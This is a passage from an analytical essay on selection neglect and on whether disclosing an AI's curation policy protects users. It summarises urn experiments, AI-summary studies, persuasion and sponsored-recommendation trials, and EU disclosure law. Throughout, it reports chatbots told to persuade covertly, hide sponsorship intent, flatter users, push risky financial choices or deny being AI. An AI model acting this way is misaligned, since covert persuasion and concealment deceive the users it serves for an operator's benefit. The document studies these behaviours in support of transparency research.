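Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully, to 1, for someone who averages only the visible numbers. Over eight tasks, the 74 people who faced selection scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 40 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. These averages combine people who corrected fully with people who did not correct at all. About half of the participants who faced selection followed a consistent strategy, and 87% of those did one or the other.

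Enke ran further treatments to test why people ignore the missing numbers, and concludes that for many people those numbers never come to mind. When participants were asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above or only from below 100, almost 80% got it right, which suggests that most could have worked out what the missing numbers were. In another treatment, the computer left numbers out at random, so participants had only to count each missing one as 100, but many still averaged just the visible numbers.

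The other treatments support this conclusion. A one-line hint to "also pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown" cut the average neglect score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Making the visible numbers harder to average raised neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the missing number was 70 in every task compared. Participants who had already done six similar tasks, and learned the true average after each, neglected the missing numbers as much as other participants did.

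Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect, in a game where people decide whether to invest after seeing how others' investments turned out. The players knew exactly how the data came about. The error was greater when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because such investors avoid bad projects and so leave fewer failures for others to see.

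### When a person picks the evidence

In the Valencia and Bonn experiments, a computer selected the evidence by a fixed rule. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), people who profited from misleading the receiver chose which evidence to show. The 414 participants, students from Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver.

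In one experiment, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability and held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, while in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of them, depending on the treatment. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when the stated probability was higher, and the receiver earned more, on average, when it was more accurate. Both knew how many balls the sender had, but nobody told the receiver how the sender chose which ones to show.

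Suppose the sender shows a single A. If he had only one ball, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If he had 50 and always showed the best one, the A would be almost uninformative and the correct answer would be 50%, because 99.5% of such draws from a yellow urn contain at least one A. Receivers gave 82% on average in the first case and 64% in the second. They understood that a sender with more balls could be choosier, but did not lower their estimates enough.

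Part of this gap is justified, because a minority of senders seemed unwilling to deceive. When the urn was yellow, they often showed bad balls although they had good ones, so an A was somewhat better evidence than the 50% suggests. Farina and colleagues allowed for this by comparing receivers' answers with the best response to what senders did. Receivers who saw one ball from a sender with 50 were still about 10 percentage points too optimistic, compared with 5 points when the sender had only the ball he showed. For messages of the same quality, moving from a sender with no choice to one with 50 balls lowered receivers' estimates by about two-thirds as much as it should have.

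After every round, these receivers also saw the urn's color and all the balls the sender could have shown, helpful feedback that a chatbot's users lack.

Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern by assuming that some receivers take evidence at face value and the rest reason correctly, which resembles the split among Enke's participants. Forcing senders to show as many balls as allowed would have changed little, since those with ten or 50 balls nearly always did so already. When senders had ten balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's estimate from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls there was no such gain, and the correlation was 0.23 when they could show one ball and 0.15 when they could show three. If AI systems are similar, a longer list of sources may not help users much when the system chooses from far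 more than 50.

### Why the results differ

To correct for selection, a receiver has to think of the missing evidence, know how it came to be missing, and do the arithmetic. Different experiments made different steps difficult.

The Transparent group knew the exact selection rule and that the computer drew five balls per round, so they could tell when some were missing. They only had to divide the red balls by the total. Even so, about 16% of their guesses fitted the visible balls better than the full set of draws. Enke's participants also knew the exact rule, but they had to average several numbers, which seems to have distracted them from the ones they could not see. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the difference between their results and Enke's.

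This may also explain why a reminder worked in Bonn but not in Valencia. Enke's hint roughly halved neglect among people who already knew the selection rule and could apply it once reminded. Students in the Fuzzy group had a similar reminder in their instructions, but no rule to apply. A general warning that an AI system shows only some of the evidence would leave its users in the same position as the Fuzzy group.

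Farina and colleagues' receivers had to work out the selection rule from the sender's interests. They knew what the sender wanted and how many balls he had, and they partly corrected for the selection. The experiments are only loosely comparable because they used different tasks and measures, and none of them varied the rule's precision, its complexity and the sender's motives together.

### Is it reasonable to assume a random sample?

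One could reply that the students in the Fuzzy and Opaque groups made no mistake. If they had no idea how the computer chose, it might have favored blue as easily as red, and the two possibilities would seem to cancel out. López-Pérez and colleagues treat the students' behavior as compatible with Bayes' rule, provided the students' prior ignores selection.

The cancellation fails because the sample is also evidence about which way the rule leans. Take a student in the Fuzzy group who gives even odds to two rules: the true one, and its mirror image, which shows every blue ball and each red one with probability 10%. In the first round, she sees two red balls and nothing else. Under the mirror-image rule, this could happen only if all five draws were red and three of them stayed hidden, which is very unlikely. She should therefore conclude that the computer is probably hiding blue balls. Working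 through Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Red balls in the urn | Taking the two balls at face value | Even odds on the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 11% |
| 40 | 30% | 53% |
| 60 | 68% | 36% |

She started with no view on which color the rule favored, yet after a single round her best guess is 40, not 60.

The reply is stronger for the Opaque group, who did not know that the computer had drawn five balls and so could not tell how many were missing. It is also stronger when there is little evidence and the source has no obvious leaning. But it can justify only the students' guesses, not their confidence. Someone who does not know the selection rule has an extra reason to be unsure, yet the students in the Opaque group were as confident as those who knew the rule exactly. The reply does not apply to a user who asks a seller's chatbot about the seller's own product, because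 she has a good idea which way the selection leans.

### AI summaries

An experiment on AI search summaries comes closer to everyday use. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries drew only on the headlines and extracts shown on the page.

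The summaries still shifted attitudes. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favorably than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points less favorably. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also made people less willing to use the product and changed their views on regulating it, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. People who trusted AI more tended to shift further.

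A summary of four of the twelve results should not have influenced a receiver who had read all twelve, whatever rule had produced it, because she had already seen all the evidence it drew on. But participants may not have read everything. Those who skimmed the page may have relied on the summary, and others may have taken its one-sidedness as a sign that the AI had weighed the evidence and found one side stronger. Both would be mistakes about the selection rule, though the experiment cannot separate them from the effect of reading the same points twice. Participants could not click on the results, and the study measured attitudes only once, right afterwards.

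In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice such influence. Their 278 participants rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, after reading each product's description. They rated the products again after each of two further sources, an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews, each of which was either positive or negative. The researchers rewrote the judgments in Amazon's own summaries to produce a favorable and an unfavorable version.

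On a five-point scale, the AI summaries moved people's attitudes 0.89 points toward the summary's view when shown before the reviews, but only 0.39 points when shown after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. On Amazon and Google, the AI summary usually comes first.

Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and people can be swayed by a source they do not find helpful. If the conclusion is right, general skepticism about AI may not protect people much, because these participants already said they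 preferred the reviews.

The reviews themselves were a selected sample. The positive sets contained only four- and five-star reviews and the negative sets only one- and two-star reviews, with the stars removed. Yet 89% of participants indicated that they had all the information they needed when the reviews and the summary agreed, and 81% did when the two conflicted. Some participants asked for reviews of the opposite kind, or for the overall distribution of ratings, which would have shown how unusual the four reviews were.

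AI answers may also make people more certain. In a fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' beliefs moved towards the ends of the scale after they read the AI's response, although the study did not test how the AI selected its evidence. Language models make similar errors when they receive evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues found that twelve of fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumors when a selection of true fragments suggested them but did not establish them.

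### From urns to chatbots

The percentages from the urn experiments do not apply to chatbots. The Valencia rule was ten times as likely to show a red ball as a blue one, and a milder rule would have caused smaller errors. The students also had to choose among three answers and could not look anything up. A chatbot's user may already know something about the subject, and can open the sources or ask for opposing evidence.

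However, she is likely to do so only if she suspects that something is missing, and the students who did not know the rule were no less confident than those who did. Her task is also harder than theirs because she does not know how many items the system could have shown her, and the items may repeat one another. Many students gave wrong answers even though the experimenters paid them for correct ones.

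There is some evidence that selection neglect occurs outside the laboratory. López-Pérez and colleagues cite work by Koehler and Mercer, who found that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds, and that both expert and novice investors respond as if the companies had not selected which funds to advertise. People have good reason to expect selection in this setting.

The claim that users of AI systems make the same mistake therefore rests on experiments that each test only part of it. The urn experiments varied what people knew about the selection rule but did not involve AI. The two studies of AI summaries found that selected or slanted text influences people, but neither varied what people knew about how the text was produced, so they cannot show how much of that influence would disappear if people knew the rule.

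## What happens when people are told what the AI is trying to do

Several experiments published in 2026 varied what people knew about an AI system that was trying to influence them. They tested forms of *policy disclosure*, which means telling users about the curation policy's aim, its rule, or the evidence pool it drew on. Disclosure roughly halved the AI's influence on political opinions in two sets of experiments, but made no clear difference to what people chose in a shopping experiment.

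### Quoting the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy proposals. They told the chatbot to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

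The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no disclosure. The second saw a card, followed by a permanent banner, stating that the content was AI-generated. The third group's card also explained that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, that it would use facts and expert opinions, and that it would not admit to persuading them. The card quoted the main instructions word for word.

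Support for the proposal rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points with the quoted instructions. People who read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure, so leaving early does not explain the smaller rise. They were also more likely to disagree openly with the chatbot at least once (15.5%, compared with 7.1%). They found the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and were more in favor of penalizing it.

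The experiment cannot show which part of the card caused the drop. Some of the drop may also have occurred because people who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their opinion did not want to admit that it had.

### Why the AI label did nothing

The label failed even though almost 98% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. They learned almost nothing new from it, because 98% of the people who saw no label also knew that they had been talking to an AI.

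A label can tell people something new and still not change how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about policies, where the author is less obvious. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive with either label or none. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result for conversations. A language model that argued against people's unfounded beliefs was about equally effective whether the researchers presented it as a human expert or as an AI.

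The theory would predict this. The statement "An AI wrote this" gives a receiver no information about the selection rule, because an AI may select evidence for the proposal, against it, or evenly. The quoted instructions showed people which way the selection leaned.

### A general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much less specific disclosure on 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation with the AI, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

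In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When the researchers averaged points instead of percentages, the reduction was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

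Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. This made no measurable difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5 points, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People may also not have needed to be told the side, because an AI that argues for one side reveals which one in its first reply.

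The estimate that the warning halved persuasion depends on how much the AI persuaded people who saw no warning, which is hard to tell from this design. The AI argued against people's starting views whenever those views were clear. People who give an extreme answer partly by chance tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without a conversation, and here that would look like persuasion. Suppose views moved by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, but 2 points of each were due to chance. The warning would have cut real persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds. The comparison between people who saw a warning and people who did not is still sound, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

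### Labels on sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice instead of an opinion. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500, and participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly marked one-fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

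The researchers also asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
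| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. When it did, the warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4). Picking at random would have led 20% of people to choose a sponsored book, so the persuading chatbot added about 41 points. Even a 15-point drop would have removed only 37% of that increase, a smaller share than the political disclosures removed. The comparison between people who saw labels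 and those who did not is a little weaker than it looks, because those who saw them took part in a separate study two weeks later.

Hiding the intent made the chatbot's promotion less persuasive but much harder to detect. The models toned it down to avoid notice, but people still chose a sponsored book twice as often as they would have by chance.

The low detection score among people who saw labels is odd, because the labels identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored without connecting the sponsorship to how the chatbot talked about it. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. Once the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot, including the one with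 labels. People seem to have learned something from this explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

### Why the results differ

A "Sponsored" label reveals only part of what the chatbot did. Besides praising sponsored books, it undersold the others, adding caveats to them far more often than to sponsored ones and giving many of them flat, minimal descriptions. Of the techniques Salvi and colleagues measured, these two had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book. The association may not be causal, because the researchers did not control when the models used each technique. A reader can discount praise for a sponsored book if she distrusts it, but she cannot work out what the chatbot would otherwise have told her about the other four.

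The disclosure's level of detail cannot be the whole explanation, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. People's existing knowledge may matter more. Someone discussing the death penalty already has an opinion and some arguments, while someone looking for a novel knows little that would help her question the chatbot's account of a book she has never heard of. Salvi and colleagues' participants also had to choose one of the books and were asked not to look them up elsewhere. A real shopper could read reviews if she thought to do so.

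Two other experiments fit this explanation fairly well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. These users had no independent account of the conflict, and the chatbot was telling them what they probably wanted to hear. But everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much the flattery influenced people in the first place.

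The largest reduction came from an interface that pointed out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. For half of them, the interface tagged manipulative replies. When they clicked a reply, it highlighted the manipulative phrase and named the tactic and the hidden aim. These people's beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's aim. The chatbot's aims were more alarming than promoting a novel or a housing policy, so people may have been more willing to resist once they knew them.

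None of these experiments separately varied the topic, the detail of the disclosure, and access to other sources. The explanation is therefore a conjecture based on comparing studies that differ in many ways.

### What full discounting would look like

Half the persuasive effect remained after people read the chatbot's instructions. They may have discounted what it said too little, but showing that requires a benchmark for how much they should have discounted it.

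Suppose that the side an AI argues for is unrelated to which side is right, and that the receiver knows this. The assumption is realistic for an AI that argues for whatever its operator wants. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could lower it. Learning that the AI will argue in favor of a claim should then leave the receiver's belief where it was. By Bayes plausibility, the conversation that follows should not move her on average either:

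Average posterior when the AI argues in favor = Pr(true | AI argues in favor) = Pr(true)

A particular conversation can still change her belief, which should rise if the case is stronger than she would expect from an AI with these instructions and fall if it is weaker.

Suppose a user starts at 50% and knows that the assistant always shows the three most favorable of ten studies. For 92% of products, all three are favorable and her belief rises to 55%. For the other 8%, the assistant has to include an unfavorable study, so she can infer that at most two of the ten were favorable, and her belief drops almost to zero. Her average belief stays at 50%, compared with 85% for the user who took the studies for a random sample. The benchmark is therefore an average shift of zero for full discounting and 35 points for no discounting.

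The British participants still shifted by 6.3 points, but this does not prove that they failed to discount. One reason is that the benchmark applies to the average over all the proposals the chatbot might have to defend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 from a list of 688, favoring those on which a chatbot had persuaded people most in earlier research. If the arguments for these proposals are unusually good, even a perfect receiver should become more favorable to them. Similarly, the user's correct belief is 55%, not 50%, if we look only at products for which the assistant found three favorable studies.

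The chatbot may also have made a better case than people expected. The card disclosed the chatbot's aim and method, but not how much evidence it could draw on. Suppose the user knows that the assistant shows its three best studies, but thinks it has five to choose from when it has ten. Three favorable studies raise her belief to 75%, and her average belief over many products is 69%. A user who assumed the studies were a random sample would shift by 35 points on average, so knowing the selection rule cuts the shift almost in half, to 19 points. She reasons correctly from what she knows, and the remaining shift comes entirely from her mistake about the number of studies available. People could easily make that mistake about a language model, which has learned from far more text than any human campaigner could read.

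Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale measured attitudes, not probabilities. It combined support for a proposal with judgments about whether the proposal was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. A voter's support need not rise in proportion to her belief that a policy will work. Suppose her support is 40, 45 or 70 points when she thinks the probability that it will work is 40%, 50% or 60%. If a conversation is equally likely to move her from 50% to 40% or to 60%, her average belief does not change, but her average support rises from 45 to 55. She may also support a policy more because the chatbot mentioned a benefit she cares about and had never considered.

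Choices are even further from the benchmark because they can shift while average belief stays the same, as with the judge's verdicts. Suppose each of five books has a 30% chance of suiting a reader. The chatbot's account of the sponsored book raises her estimate for it to 50% in six cases out of ten and lowers it to zero in the rest, and she learns nothing about the other four books. She then takes the sponsored book 60% of the time, although her beliefs are correct throughout. She also benefits, since her choice suits her 42% of the time instead of 30%.

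The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment probably learned much less than this, since the chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book. But if readers often chose sponsored books after a warning, that is not in itself evidence that they failed to discount the praise. The computer assigned sponsorship at random, so the label gave them no reason to think a book was worse than the others.

A proper test would use questions with known answers, chosen without regard to how persuasive the AI is on them. The AI would argue for a randomly assigned side, and participants would give their answers as probabilities. Until someone runs such a test, the urn experiments, in which researchers could calculate the correct answer, remain the better evidence that people discount too little.

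### When people discount too much

A warning can also lead people to reject sound evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, chose 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view, with instructions to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favoring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

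The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%. Among participants who saw it, 22% gave up their original view completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. They also wrote more and argued harder with the chatbot, as the British participants had done after reading their chatbot's instructions. If the economists are right, the message made people's beliefs less accurate. Their doubts were reasonable given what they had read, but the message had little to do with how ChatGPT chose its arguments in that conversation.

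It is harder to tell whether the British card had the same side effect. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of that chatbot's checkable claims as accurate, so the card halved the influence of mostly true statements. That reduction may still have been appropriate, because the three favorable studies were also genuine and it was right to discount them heavily.

A strong case can persuade people even when they know that an AI is trying to change their minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and some participants knew beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points. This was not detectably less than the drop among participants who did not know, although the margin of error allows for a drop up to 6 points smaller. The AI was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned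 counterarguments.

What a truthful persuader can say depends on what is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* found that GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to use only accurate information. If a receiver knows that an AI is limited in this way, a strong factual case from it is evidence for its side, even if the AI would have argued for that side anyway.

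None of these disclosure experiments gave the same warning to people talking to a balanced chatbot, so they can't show whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is equally true of a balanced chatbot, because it describes what language models can do. Suppose a user reads such a warning, sees three favorable studies that really are a random sample, and treats them as the best three of ten. She ends up 55% confident when she should be 89% confident.

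Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI after their warning, which is somewhat reassuring. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, trust fell and influence did not, so influence could also fall without a drop in trust.

The closest thing to a comparison with an honest AI comes from a study of feedback rather than warnings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer in some groups and the wrong answer in others. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were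 38% and 48%, so people did not tell the two apart. Feedback let people distinguish good advice from bad, which a warning that applies equally to both cannot do.

### Seeing the same warning every day

Each disclosure experiment showed people a warning or label in a single session, but a regular user would see it many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure. Even in a single session, only 79% of those who saw the chatbot's instructions correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards, although participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds and the banner remained visible throughout the chat.

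Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that if the card affected only people who remembered it, it reduced the shift in their attitudes by 8.6 points. If only 40% of regular users still noticed the card after some months, and it still worked as well on them, the average reduction across all regular users would be about 3.4 points, half the average reduction in the experiment.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly this would happen. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers about possible errors did not substantially reduce trust in AI answers, and suggests that people stop noticing standard banners, but it did not follow anyone over time. Smith and colleagues designed their interface with this problem in mind. In early interviews, people rarely used a permanent panel listing every manipulative tactic, and several found it overwhelming. The final version interrupts the user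 once, after the chatbot's third reply, then adds only small clickable tags. It worked for a conversation of seven to ten messages, but it is unknown whether people would still read the tags after a few weeks.

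## What a useful disclosure must contain, and how it could be checked

Regular users are unlikely to read a long disclosure every day, so it should be short and contain whatever corrects their beliefs most. The earlier example, in which an assistant shows a user three favorable studies, lets us compare the options. Her prior that the product works is 50%, and each study is favorable with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it does not.

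### What each kind of disclosure is worth

Suppose she learns only that an AI picked the studies. If it showed her every favorable study in a pool of ten, her posterior should be 0.4%. If it instead showed her the three least favorable studies to put her off the product, all ten must be favorable, which gives a likelihood ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ = 1,024 and a posterior of 99.9%. She therefore cannot tell whether her estimate of 89% is too high or too low.

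If she also learns that the AI wants the product to look good, she knows 89% is the most the studies could justify, but not how far below it the right answer lies. If she also learns the selection rule (the AI shows three favorable studies whenever the pool has them), she can narrow the range to between 50% and 89%. If she then learns that the pool held ten studies, she can calculate the exact answer, 55%.

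The assistant could also disclose the tally of the pool, meaning how many of its studies are favorable and how many are not. Each favorable study multiplies the odds that the product works by 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each unfavorable one divides them by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. With f favorable and u unfavorable studies,

Posterior odds = prior odds × 2^f ÷ 3^u

If 4 of the 10 studies are favorable, the odds are 16 ÷ 729, or 0.02, and the posterior is 2%. If 8 of the 10 are favorable, the odds are 256 ÷ 9, or 28, and the posterior is 97%.

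| What the user knows, besides the three favorable studies | Correct posterior |
|---|---|
| An AI picked them | 0.4% to 99.9% |
| Also its aim: to make the product look good | 0.4% to 89% |
| Also its rule: three favorable studies whenever it has them | 50% to 89% |
| Also the size of the pool: ten | 55% |
| The tally: 4 of 10 favorable | 2% |
| The tally: 8 of 10 favorable | 97% |

The size of the pool is of little use to her unless she knows the selection rule, but a tally of the favorable studies would help even if nobody knew the rule. Whether the product works affects how many of the ten studies are favorable, and the assistant then picks three of the ten. Once she knows how many are favorable, she learns nothing more about whether the product works from the assistant's choice, whether it chose the three to sell the product, by accident or at random.

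Describing the selection rule keeps the user from being misled but does not give her the missing evidence. Suppose half of all products work, the assistant always shows the three most favorable of ten studies on a product, and the user must judge whether each product works. If she takes the studies for a random sample, she is right 52% of the time. Knowing the rule and the number of studies raises this only to 58%, while knowing how many of the ten were favorable raises it to 91%. Even with a random sample of three studies, she would be right only 77% of the time.

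### What a tally leaves out

Someone has to decide what counts as the pool. Suppose the assistant finds 10 studies, 8 of them favorable, but misses 10 others that are all unfavorable. The posterior would be 97% based on the first 10 studies, but 0.05% based on all 20. The assistant could count the pages its search returned, but the search engine would already have left out others. Trial registries help for some medical questions, because researchers list their trials there before they know the results.

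The studies may also depend on one another. If six of the eight favorable ones are reports of the same trial, the user has only three independent favorable results and two unfavorable ones, and her posterior should be 47%. Web pages often repeat each other, so counting pages can greatly overstate the number of independent results.

The quality of the studies matters too. If the two unfavorable studies are large trials that give the right answer 95% of the time, each divides the odds by 19 instead of 3. The posterior is then 41%, although the tally is still 8 out of 10. The assistant could group the repeated reports and give the better trials more weight. But the user would then have to trust its grouping and weights, which brings back part of the original problem.

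### What European law requires

The disclosure that European law requires for chatbots is the first in the table, and it helps users least. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems such as chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explains that this should help people make informed decisions about the system's output and calibrate their trust in it. But the notice has to cover only the system's "artificial, non-human nature", not how it selects evidence. In the persuasion experiments, nearly everyone already knew they were dealing with an AI, and the label made no difference.

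AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, must also disclose whom they are acting for, which is a useful clue to their aim. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify does not cover recommender systems, or AI search that does not generate or modify content.

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. These must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This information describes part of the selection rule, but users may not be able to work out from it what the rule does.

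In the earlier feed example, the infuriating post outranked the calm one because a reply counted ten times as much as a like. If a reply had counted less than five times as much, the calm post would have come first. A platform could truthfully explain that it considers likes and replies, and that it values replies more because they show real conversation, but a user would still not know which post comes first. Article 27 also does not cover the posts that the system left out.

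The same law separately requires platforms to show users that an item is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, and the main parameters that determined who sees it. So the user learns the advertiser's aim and something about why she sees the advertisement, but nothing about how the advertiser chose which facts to include.

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which the European Union has applied in full since 10 October 2025, goes further. If an online advertiser uses personal data to target a political advertisement, people who see it must be able to learn which groups it targets, which criteria include or exclude people, and why the advertiser chose them. They must also be told whether an AI system helped and how many people the advertisement reached. These disclosures give a fairly full rule for how the advertiser selected its audience, but not for how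 it selected its evidence. A voter could learn that a campaign targeted parents of young children, but not what it knew about the policy and left out. The regulation also provides for a public repository of online political advertisements, where she could see what the same campaign told other voters, which is closer to seeing the pool of evidence.

Strict duties can also shrink the activity they cover. Meta and Google have withdrawn from political advertising in the EU. Pulse-Z reports that their withdrawal removed about €87 million in annual spending, and that much of the activity has moved to ordinary posts and collaborations with influencers. Ordinary posts reach voters through recommenders, and platforms have to disclose much less about these than about political ads.

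### Published prompts, specifications and code

Some companies publish more than the law requires. A system prompt can reveal an aim and sometimes part of a selection rule. Grok's, for example, once contained an order to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the same prompt can produce very different policies in different models.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated and extended an earlier test of sponsored recommendations. They instructed twelve models to act as the booking assistant for a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight to Mumbai for $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored flight for $500 to $700. All the models received the same set of prompts, but the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81%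 for Qwen3.5-9B. Someone who had read all the prompts could not have predicted from them how often a particular model would recommend the sponsored flight.

One model also followed a pattern that was not in its instructions. When Maier and colleagues varied the site's commission and the user's wealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to users with $500 and about 90% of the time to users with $200,000. The commission had almost no effect, yet a published prompt would have drawn readers' attention to it.

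A model specification is a developer's general description of how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents of this kind. Users can learn the developer's aims from them, and they may contain rules about evidence, such as presenting the main views on a contested question. But these aims and rules are targets, and the developer has to test how often the model meets them.

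Published code can show part of a ranking rule exactly. When Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code in 2023, readers could see how the score combined predictions about likes, replies and other reactions. Article 27 does not require platforms to disclose this information. But the release did not include the trained models that make the predictions, so nobody could use it to reproduce their own feed.

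None of these documents can contain a tally, because the tally changes with every question and has to come with the answer. Publishing everything is not an obvious solution either. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* (2026) describes what complete transparency would look like if there were no technical obstacles, but adds that it is almost certainly not desirable. It also points out that people want transparency for other reasons, such as finding out how a platform uses their data or whether it treats some groups unfairly. A disclosure designed to correct beliefs about a product may not serve these purposes.

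### How a disclosure can mislead

All of this assumes that the disclosure is accurate, but some disclosures are false. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text and voice models disclose that they are AI when asked directly. Models often did so under ordinary instructions, but much less often when playing a role, and almost never under some instructions to conceal it. An operator who wants to deceive users can therefore suppress even this basic disclosure.

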